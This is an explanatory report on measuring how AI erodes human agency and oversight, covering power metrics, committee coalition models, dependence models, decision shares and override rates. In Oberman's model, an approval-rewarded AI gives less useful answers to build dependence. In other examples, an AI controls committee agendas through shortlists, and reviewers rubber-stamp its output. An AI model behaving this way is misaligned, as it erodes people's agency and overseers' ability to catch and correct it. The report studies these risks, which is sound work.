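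Ruiz-Serra and colleagues favour starting from individual power, a measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. It uses the probability that a person would achieve each possible goal if they pursued it, given how they really behave. The simplest version adds up these probabilities and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. On the working drinks machine, all four probabilities are 1, so the score is log2 4, or 2 bits. Without labels, a customer pressing buttons at random has a one in four chance of getting any given drink, so the probabilities add up to 1 and the score is 0. If the AI always serves coffee, the probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is again 0, so the measure detects both failures.

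The choice of measure matters even in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations and no useless switches or rewired interfaces. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and their measure of how much results reveal about goals in only 57.8% of the environments.

They also derived a minimum for that last measure, which a company could calculate from its records. For each session, the records would need to show what the user was trying to do and which of the possible goals the result satisfied. Suppose there are four equally common goals and each result satisfies one of them, so chance alone would give a 25% success rate. If users succeed 90% of the time, the results must carry at least 1.37 of the 2 bits needed to identify their goals. If they succeed 25% of the time, the minimum is 0. The minimum rises again if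 they succeed less often than chance, because results that consistently fail to satisfy users' goals also carry information about those goals. An analyst therefore has to look at the success rate as well.

Such records would miss goals that people no longer pursue. If the machine never serves soup and customers stop asking for it, the success rate goes up. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the list of goals, and they warn against training a system to raise its own score.

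### Who can settle a vote

A councillor's vote usually changes nothing by itself, so measures designed for individuals reveal little about a council. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead look at groups, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

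The paper describes three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options people consider, as the town's budget system does when none of its drafts ever proposes selling the golf course.

Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, sit on a committee that decides by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a question, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions. AI members then replace first Chloe and then Ben.

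| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | People only | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana and Ben; Ana and Chloe; Ben and Chloe | 3 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben, AI 1 | Ana and Ben; Ana and AI 1; Ben and AI 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, AI 1, AI 2 | Ana and AI 1; Ana and AI 2; AI 1 and AI 2 | 0 | 1 |

After the first replacement, Ana and Ben can still settle anything they agree on, and the AI decides when they disagree. After the second, the two AIs can settle everything without Ana, who needs at least one of them to settle anything. There are three minimal coalitions of two members each throughout, so the change is visible only in who belongs to them.

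The size of the minimal coalition is a useful measure when people leave and nobody replaces them. If Ben and Chloe resigned and Ana decided alone, it would fall from two to one. But size can mislead when AI members join. If the committee kept all three people and added two AI members, a majority would need three votes, and the larger minimal coalitions would make power look more widely shared. Yet only one of the ten possible minimal coalitions would consist entirely of people, so they could carry a vote without AI support only if all three agreed.

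Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee might reach this state sooner than the table suggests if the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, because they would in effect be one member with two votes and would decide every outcome. Anyone using these metrics therefore has to decide whether to count two copies as two members. A human dictatorship or a jury that must be unanimous would also meet the end-state condition, so we need to know who is in the coalition before treating it as a sign that humans have lost control.

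Agenda control can let an AI without a vote determine a committee's decision. Suppose Ben and Chloe are back on the committee with Ana, and they have to decide what to build on an empty site after the AI narrows three proposals down to two. Ana prefers the library, then the playground, then the car park. Ben prefers the playground, then the car park, then the library. Chloe prefers the car park, then the library, then the playground. In votes between two options, the library beats the playground, the playground beats the car park, and the car park beats the library, each by two to one. The AI can therefore get whichever result it favours by choosing the shortlist. The members vote freely each time, and two of the three prefer the winner to the only alternative they saw.

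Metrics calculated from the votes alone reveal no problem, because the coalitions are the same as in the first row of the table. To detect agenda control, we have to treat the shortlisting as part of the decision. No group of people can then obtain an option that the AI has left out, so every minimal coalition consists of the AI and two people. We can do this only after someone has found out who drew up the shortlist. If any member could add a proposal, the people would formally be decisive again, though a member would still have to think of the missing option.

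The town whose AI drafts its budget has a more extreme version of the same problem, because its council receives only one option. Every councillor is human, so a calculation from the membership list and the voting rules would show complete human control.

### What a person could once have done alone

An AI adviser has neither a vote nor any power to act, and people are free to ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models how it could still reduce their power. A driver starts by checking the directions from an assistant, which are usually right, and so gradually stops checking. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not reconstruct the route alone. In the model, reliance is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each exchange:

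next reliance = (1 − decay) × reliance + boost × (1 − reliance)

The boost depends on how strongly the adviser's message encourages dependence, and the decay is how quickly people return to acting independently. Oberman defines a disempowerment index as what the initial person could have attained without the AI, minus what the person can expect to attain now. Oberman evaluates both by what the initial person wanted.

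In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone, they would choose the hard task every time. If the adviser always suggests the easy task and the person follows it 30% of the time, they attain 0.7 on average and the index is 0.3.

The fixed reference point is the person as they were at the start, because a reference that changed with the person could hide the loss. Suppose that after years of reliance, the person could do the hard task alone only 70% of the time. Comparing them with this weakened self would show no loss. If the adviser had instead persuaded them that the easy task was worth just as much, judging by their new wishes would also show no loss.

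Fixing the reference also has drawbacks. Someone who came to prefer the easy task after careful thought would still count as disempowered. For a town, the initial wishes would eventually belong to residents who had died or moved away. The index also compares present circumstances with the original ones without isolating what caused the change, so a flood could raise it even if nobody used AI.

Oberman splits the index into three parts, which helps when people are content. The first is how far their circumstances have already worsened. The second is how much less they could guarantee themselves from now on, whatever the adviser said. The third is a credit, subtracted from the other two, for help the adviser actually gives. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would attain 1 every time and the index would be 0. But they could guarantee only 0.7, because they would follow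 the advice 30% of the time even if it changed. The overall index misses this dependence because it happens to work out well, but the second part detects it. Oberman links the second part to the republican idea of freedom, on which people are unfree if they are subject to another's arbitrary will, even if it is never used against them.

The model also gives a reason to distrust approval ratings. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an AI rate its answers more highly. An AI rewarded for approval can then gain by giving slightly less useful answers that build dependence, if the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the initial loss. With the numbers in the paper, this strategy produces no net gain in sessions of up to 15 exchanges but does in sessions of 16. The same numbers imply that, without a session limit, the AI would build reliance for 64 exchanges, until the person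 followed it about 47% of the time. Its approval would end up higher than at the start, while what the person could guarantee would have fallen by almost half. A test on the first day would not have detected this, because reliance started at zero. These figures come from a deliberately simple model that Oberman did not fit to data from real users.

The model leaves out changes in what people want, which Oberman reserves for future work. It also leaves out the loss of unaided skill. It assumes that both the reference person and the present person always keep their original abilities, so the present person does the hard task as well as ever whenever they ignore the advice. This is too optimistic for the driver who can no longer reconstruct the route. The model also doesn't include people who use advice to make their own plans. A driver who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead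 and takes a third route is neither obeying the assistant nor ignoring it, and this is probably how we want people to use advice.

### Lost for now or lost for good

A low score on any of these measures shows that people have little influence now, but they may be able to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain influence, and they argue that each step towards that point needs its own evidence. People who have delegated a lot may still have effective rights to decide, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

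In the committee of Ana and two AIs, Ana has already lost the power to settle anything herself. Whether people can recover that power depends on who can change the committee's membership. If residents elect the members each spring, they can vote the AIs out. If changing the membership requires a majority of the committee, the AIs decide whether they stay. We should therefore work out the decisive coalitions twice, once for ordinary decisions and once for changes to who makes them.

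Even with a clear right to remove the AIs, people might not be able to do so. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux said that people might no longer have the expertise to take over, and that removing AI from many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. He and Moon recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires maintaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

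Empowerment can account for recovery if we calculate it over different lengths of time. Suppose the town's system began ignoring the council. The council could do nothing about the budget this year, but within three years it might hire a finance officer, rebuild the accounts and write its own budget. Its influence would be zero over one year and substantial over three. The loss would be permanent only if the council's influence stayed at zero however long it had. Nobody can calculate that far ahead, but the town can still estimate how long recovery would take and compare that with how long it could manage without a working budget.

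### What each measure would need

Nobody has computed any of these measures for a whole society. Computing empowerment or POWER requires knowing what would follow from every possible action, including those nobody has ever taken. A town council voting on 20 separate budget amendments has more than a million possible combinations of results, but the town produces only one budget a year. Even for simulated agents, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as notoriously demanding to compute, so researchers often approximate it.

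Measuring individual power takes less detail about actions, but it requires a list of goals, including ones people don't currently have, and the chance of achieving each. No society has agreed on such a list. A national total of individual scores could also rise while many people lost influence, because one person's gain can be another's loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments.

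The RAND metrics are the most practical for formal bodies, where minutes and rules show who votes and how many votes settle a question. Moon and Boudreaux intend them for a wide variety of decisions, but they are harder to apply to the economy or culture. Nobody votes on the price of bread or on which songs become popular, so an analyst would first have to decide what counts as a decision and who took part.

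Oberman's index requires a record of what people wanted and could do before they began using AI, and for many users it is too late to make one. It also has to distinguish relying on the AI from agreeing with it. A driver who takes the recommended road may have planned to go that way anyway, and we could only tell by knowing what he would have done without the advice. Oberman's results also cover only one person and one adviser. In the model, a limit on the AI's influence helps because the AI cannot change it, but in a real society the people who enforce the limit would probably take advice from AI too.

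A single committee is much easier to study. In an afternoon, a town clerk could list its members, its voting rule and who wrote each shortlist. It would take an experiment to find out whether the committee would get a different result if it asked for one, or could manage if the AI stopped working.

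## What share of decisions do people still make?

The human decision share is the fraction of decisions of a given kind that people make. In the town whose AI drafts its budget, the councillors still cast the final vote on every budget decision. If whoever casts that vote counts as making the decision, the town's human decision share for budgets is 100%. That describes the town poorly, but the share is more practical to measure than empowerment or decisive coalitions, because a company or a regulator can count millions of decisions without working out what would have happened otherwise.

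Kulveit and colleagues propose several counts of this kind for the economy. They would track AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They would also measure how wealth is divided between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people. Economists have a rough estimate of something related to AI's share of GDP, but the figures for corporate decisions are mostly executives' guesses.

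### AI's share of the economy

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* points out that the American national accounts, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles, have no line for AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, treated the AI sector as a single entity and put American "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1% of the economy. In June 2026 the bureau's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental official statistics on the size of the AI economy within the year.

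The $250 billion figure doesn't quite measure what Kulveit and colleagues want to know. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that it is roughly what buyers spend each year on AI computing power. Suppose an insurer replaces claims handlers who earned $2 million a year with an AI service that costs $100,000. Measured by spending, AI's part of the economy grows by only $100,000, although AI now does work that used to cost $2 million. The $1.9 million difference goes to the insurer's owners or customers, and statisticians don't record it under AI.

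Falling prices make the problem worse. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI production is growing by roughly 2,600% a year, so each year's output is about 27 times the last. Spending has grown far more slowly, because each dollar buys much more. AI could therefore take over a large part of an economy's work while its share of spending hardly changed.

Even an exact figure for AI spending would not show whether people are in charge. A hospital might spend heavily on AI and have people check everything it produces, while an investment fund might spend little and let AI choose every trade.

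### What companies report

IBM (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for corporate decisions. Between February and April, it surveyed 2,000 chief executives and other senior leaders in 33 countries and regions. They estimated that AI makes 25% of certain operational decisions without human intervention, and expected this to reach 48% by 2030. The question covered only decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified", which roughly means those a company can reduce to rules.

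That restriction matters because these are the decisions a company would hand over first. They would not include closing a factory or buying a competitor, so the 25% is weak evidence about the major decisions that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. On those, IBM reports only that 64% of the executives were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. The 25% is also a guess by people who see very few of their companies' routine decisions, and it comes from a survey by a company that sells AI. Repeating the question every year might still reveal a trend, but executives will probably count more decisions as codifiable as AI improves, so each year's percentage would cover a different set of decisions.

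Other surveys measure whether AI is present at all. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries said AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, play some decision-making role in their organisations. Respondents would have said yes whether an agent only reordered printer paper or set all the firm's prices. An older survey of 603 business and technology leaders, from July 2025, gives some idea of the order in which firms hand over decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are out of date, but firms are unlikely to have started with their largest decisions.

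Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. This suggests that executives had not handed over most of their work to AI. But hours of use are weak evidence about their largest decisions, because a chief executive can read an AI's list of three possible acquisitions in a minute.

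The best source on what happens inside companies is *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study funded partly by Google. Armstrong, Shah and their colleagues interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. In most cases a person stayed involved, and the companies reported no significant layoffs from AI. But the person's job changed from doing a task to supervising it. Lawyers who used to search contracts reviewed clauses that the AI had found, and doctors corrected notes that it had written from recordings of their appointments.

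The study does not count decisions, and its examples show why counting them would be hard. At one technology company, an AI model reads each customer's question and sorts it into a category, and an older, scripted program then sends the standard reply for that category. The company chose this arrangement because it could not predict what the model would write. An auditor could justify putting the human share of decisions at 0%, because software handles each case, or at 100%, because people decided what every reply would be.

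Companies may also not know where AI is involved. Armstrong and Shah found that individual employees' use was hard to track, and that some AI features appeared in software the companies already had, without managers or staff choosing to adopt them. They studied mostly established firms, which change slowly, and these firms began discussing agents only near the end of the research. A new company built around agents might look very different.

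None of these figures is in money, so they do not show how much AI systems spend unsupervised. A company could in principle calculate this by adding up the payments that no person approved, but it would first have to decide what counts as supervision. If a manager lets an AI spend up to €50,000 a month and never looks at the payments, one accountant might call all of that spending supervised because a person set the limit, and another might call none of it supervised. Retailers and trading firms faced the same question with simpler software long before language models.

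### Billions of decisions in a public database

Online moderation is one of the few areas where companies have to declare whether a machine made each decision. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons and submit it to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. In each statement, the platform reports whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

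In one 180-day period, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, and 43% of the decisions the platforms reported were fully automated. The other 57% includes partly automated decisions, so the share that people made without automation was smaller than that.

The platforms' own labels are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports the platforms must publish for the same period.

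TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram, which filed more than a third of the statements, marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their summary reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X took practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, but its summary report gives very high levels of full automation.

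These labelling choices can outweigh any real trend. If Pinterest, which filed 169 million statements, had labelled its partly automated decisions as fully automated, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would have been about 27 percentage points higher, with no change in who made the decisions.

Many decisions also seem to be missing from the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but the database contains fewer than 200,000 of them. X reported nearly 21 million such actions, and the database contains none. We therefore cannot trust the database's total or any human share calculated from it.

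Before this period began, the European Commission aligned the categories in the database with those in the summary reports so that outsiders could find mismatches. Trujillo and colleagues did find mismatches, and they recommend clearer definitions of full and partial automation, and automatic checks before a platform can publish its report. Such checks would catch missing or badly formatted entries, but not false entries in the correct format.

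Even a truthful entry would leave out a lot. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a record should answer so that a later reader can understand and challenge a decision. The database's format fully covers four of them. For example, it has no place to record why the case needed judgement or whether someone else could work through the decision again. Brandes also had a language model code 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, and checked its coding. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. An outsider can therefore count automated decisions but usually cannot tell whether a person would have decided the same way.

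It is also unclear how much influence people lose when moderation is automated. A platform's staff might write a rule against selling counterfeit watches and have software apply it to ten million listings. The software would make almost all of the individual decisions, but the staff would still largely determine the results, because changing the rule would change them.

### The denominator problem

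The share of decisions that people make depends on what is counted. Imagine a firm that makes 10,000 purchasing decisions a year. Of these, 9,900 are worth €100 each (€990,000 in total) and 100 are worth €100,000 each (€10 million in total). If the firm lets AI make all the small ones, people make only 1% of the decisions but still decide how to spend 91% of the money.

| Who decides | Human share by count | Human share by value |
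|---|---|---|
| People make every decision | 100% | 100% |
| AI makes all the small decisions | 1% | 91% |
| AI makes the small decisions and ten of the large ones | 0.9% | 82% |
| AI makes the small decisions and drafts the shortlist for every large one | 1% | 91% |

A newspaper could accurately report either that AI makes 99% of the firm's decisions or that people control 90% of its spending. If firms generally hand over small decisions first, the human share by count falls sharply early on, when little is at stake, and then hardly changes as AI begins to take over the large ones. At that point, the human share by value is a better guide. The share by count is also easy to change by accident. If the system split each small order in two, the human share would fall from 1% to 0.5%. If a manager signed one form a week covering all the small orders, the firm could say that people approved everything.

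Weighting by value has its own faults. The price of a decision does not always reflect what is at stake. Not replacing a smoke alarm, for example, may save €100 but put lives at risk. Small decisions can also have a large combined effect when one system makes them all. Dozens of human buyers would be unlikely to choose the same bad supplier in the same week, but an AI could move all €990,000 of small orders to it at once, which is nearly as much as ten large decisions are worth. For some purposes, it would make more sense to treat the system's purchasing rule as a single €990,000 decision and ask who made it.

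In the last row of the table, the AI drafts a shortlist for each large purchase and a person picks from it. This agenda control may matter more than everything else the AI does at the firm, but neither figure changes, because the firm records each decision as one act by one decision-maker. Weighting decisions by how hard they are to reverse, or by how many people they affect, would not help either. To detect the change, the firm would have to record who did what at each stage.

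### Recording AI's part in a decision

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests 14 ways for them to track the change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want to know about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A company might have plenty of people capable of oversight and still have a large gap because it decided that checking would take too long.

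One of their measures is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start training a new model, how to divide computing power between teams or whether to release a product. For each decision, staff would say whether AI generated the options that people chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. At the purchasing firm, the question about options would reveal the AI's role in drawing up the shortlist. In the town, councillors who answered honestly would report that the AI had produced the only option, written the document and made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged.

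A company could add these questions to the forms that managers already sign for major decisions. Someone would still have to decide which decisions count as high-stakes. Chan and colleagues also warn that staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. For example, a buyer who took the first name on the list has little reason to say so. Because the answers would also reveal a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up a way to collect some of this information confidentially.

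A second measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A shift from doing the work to reviewing it, similar to the one Armstrong and Shah describe in law and medicine, would be strong evidence of automation. But more time spent reviewing doesn't necessarily mean closer review. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week checking 1,000 pieces of AI-written code, or six minutes on each. A year later it spends 200 hours a week checking 10,000 pieces, or 72 seconds on each.

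Whether the oversight gap has grown depends on how much checking the code needs, and code from better AI might need less. Chan and colleagues would therefore also track defects in AI-generated work, recording how serious each one was, what kind of review the work had received and whether anyone caught the defect before the work went into use. If more defects turn up despite the same level of review, the work probably needs more oversight than it did. But a company can count only the defects it finds, and its methods may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

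The third measure is a permission list, which states what actions AI systems may take and how much human approval, if any, each requires. It is probably the easiest measure to interpret over time, because a change such as no longer requiring a signature to start a training run is a decision someone made on a specific date. However, the list does not show how often the AI uses a permission, or whether the person who signs reads anything first.

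Chan and colleagues consider these three measures the most feasible for companies to start with when tracking oversight, but they are proposing them, not reporting results. AI research is unusually well recorded because most of the work happens on computers that the company controls. A hospital or a building firm would find it much harder to log who did what, though it could still use the survey for its few largest decisions.

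### Counting use is not counting influence

Krueger objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. He argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many would be glad of the help. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. We can't tell from this figure alone whether programmers are getting twice as much of what they want or no longer know what their software does.

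More precise adoption figures would not solve this. *Counting AI*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, proposes an index that would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers to track adoption by sector and region. The index could help an investigator decide where to look, but a sector might score highly either because its workers had excellent tools or because they had stopped making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish these cases is an open research question.

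Krueger proposes adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in the sector. The MIT study illustrates what this can add. One mechanical engineer had struggled to teach himself to program electronics from online forums, but could build working prototypes once he had an AI to ask. At a pharmaceutical company, an AI tool helped staff assemble documents for drug approvals. Armstrong and Shah argue that experienced staff could use such a tool safely because they could check and correct its output, whereas a novice would not know whether to trust it. An adoption survey would not distinguish the experienced worker from the novice.

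A weakness of interviews is that people are often wrong about how they use AI, as Cheng and colleagues found when they checked people's accounts against their chat records. Asking employees whether they feel in charge would have the same problems as satisfaction surveys. It is better to ask about particular decisions, with the records at hand.

At the purchasing firm, a researcher could pick 20 of the 100 large purchases at random and go through each file with the buyer. She could ask which suppliers the buyer considered, whether any came from outside the AI's shortlist, and how the buyer would have found candidates without it. A buyer who can name a supplier that the AI left out, and explain why it was unsuitable, probably uses the shortlist for convenience. If most buyers cannot name one, the firm should not be much reassured by its 91%.

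## What does the rate at which people overrule AI show?

Counting how often the firm's buyers turn down the AI's first choice would be easier than interviewing them. This count gives the override rate, the fraction of AI recommendations or actions that a human reviewer rejects or changes. If the buyers make 100 large purchases a year and reject or change the AI's recommendation in four of them, their override rate is 4%.

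In a June 2026 RAND interview, Boudreaux proposed tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI has authority over one task or many. These trends would be rough signs of the erosion of human control that Moon and Boudreaux modelled with decisive coalitions.

Some organisations should already have data on how often reviewers overrule AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, tells organisations in *Human review* to log when a reviewer overrides an automated decision and what the reviewer considered. The log can matter legally because, as the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains, British law treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, and rubber-stamping does not count. A regulator might therefore take an override rate near zero as evidence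 of rubber-stamping, but the rate would also be near zero if the AI were nearly always right.

### Good and bad review can give the same rate

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong. A reviewer can reject a bad output or, by mistake, a good one. The override rate adds the two together:

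override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and f is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good output. For a budget or a shortlist, an error can be anything the reviewer would have rejected after looking into it properly, even if it isn't a factual mistake.

Imagine two offices that each review 10,000 recommendations a year and reject 1% of the good ones.

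| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 2% | 15% |
| Chance of catching an error (d) | 90% | 14% |
| Errors caught | 180 of 200 | 210 of 1,500 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 98 | 85 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.95% |
| Errors that get through | 20 (0.2%) | 1,290 (12.9%) |

Both offices override about 3% of recommendations, but more than 60 times as many errors get through in Office B.

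Watching the trend, as Boudreaux advises, doesn't solve this. In an office where the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and f is again 1%, the override rate is 9.9%. If a better AI cuts the error rate to 2%, the override rate falls to 2.8%. If the AI stays the same but the reviewers get careless and catch only 20% of errors, the rate falls to 2.9%. Uncaught errors, however, go from 1% of recommendations to 0.2% in the first case and to 8% in the second.

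The override rate is more informative when the AI's error rate is known. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing it. By the same reasoning, if 15% of an AI's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 3% of all outputs, at least 12% of the outputs are wrong and get through, because each override can catch at most one wrong output.

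Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate can reveal poor review, but it cannot confirm that reviewers are catching the errors. If an AI is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer rejects 3% of its output at random, the two rates match, but the reviewer still misses 97% of the errors.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice it and then be willing to reject the AI's output. If Office B's reviewers noticed 70% of errors but rejected only a fifth of those they noticed, d would be 14%. Training them to notice every error would raise d only to 20%.

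Polish job centres had a similar problem from 2014 to 2019, when they used a scoring formula, much simpler than today's AI, to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Staff could change the result, but early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a figure below 4%.

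Staff accepted the profiling results even though 44% of local job centres said in a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff had little time to consider each case and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Staff also had to justify a decision only if it differed from the computer's, so agreeing was less work.

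Some caseworkers influenced the result through the answers they entered. The records would count those cases as agreement, so the override rate understated the staff's influence. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused on reviewers' mental limits and neglected the effects of policy, the workplace, professional norms and the technology.

The EDPS describes similar pressures in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Many employees processed its debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. More recently, the ICO examined how more than 30 British employers used automated tools in recruitment. Its March 2026 report found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes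 guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't notice the error, and the AI may be the reason. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones.

### High rates can mislead too

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, usually by applying fixed rules. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. These high rates don't show that doctors were supervising the software well, because many alerts are irrelevant and people who see a lot of them learn to dismiss alerts.

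*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined whether clinicians' overrides were justified. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of recommendations about patients' kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

People who often overrule AI may also be acting on a preference unrelated to its mistakes. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received advice from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In terms of the formula, d was no higher than f where fairness was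 concerned, so their overrides did not filter out the unfair recommendations.

People who always choose correctly when they overrule an AI can still suffer much of the harm it causes if they don't know when to overrule it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shoppers who rely on AI agents while a platform and its sellers learn to exploit the agents' weaknesses. In one version of the simulation, shoppers ignored a random half of the recommendations and picked the best product themselves, but about 40% of the harm remained.

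A rising override rate does not necessarily mean that people are taking back control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier pattern of decisions. They may have learned where the tool was weak, or just fallen back into old habits.

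### What users of a coding agent approve

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve its actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

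Most commands are safe and routine, so rejecting 3% might be about right. Anthropic suspects that many users were approving by reflex, and its planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers supports this. Users reject plans much more often, which suggests that they engage with them more, but a plan also offers more to disagree with. Someone might reject a competent plan because it made them realise that they wanted something else.

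Rejected plans are more interesting than blocked commands for measuring influence, because rejecting a plan is a way of steering the work. A rejection counts as influence only if the next plan is closer to what the user asked for. A town council could reject the first draft of every budget and get nearly the same budget back each time. To detect this, we would have to compare the drafts as well as count the rejections.

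Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

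Users can let Claude act without approval more often and also interrupt it more often. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop Claude by refusing one, and so rarely needs to interrupt, while a user who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, even though users are no more watchful in either mode.

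Anthropic plausibly interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Many interruptions are not corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user had received enough help to carry on alone in 7%.

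Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one directs the work without overruling Claude, although Claude came up with the options.

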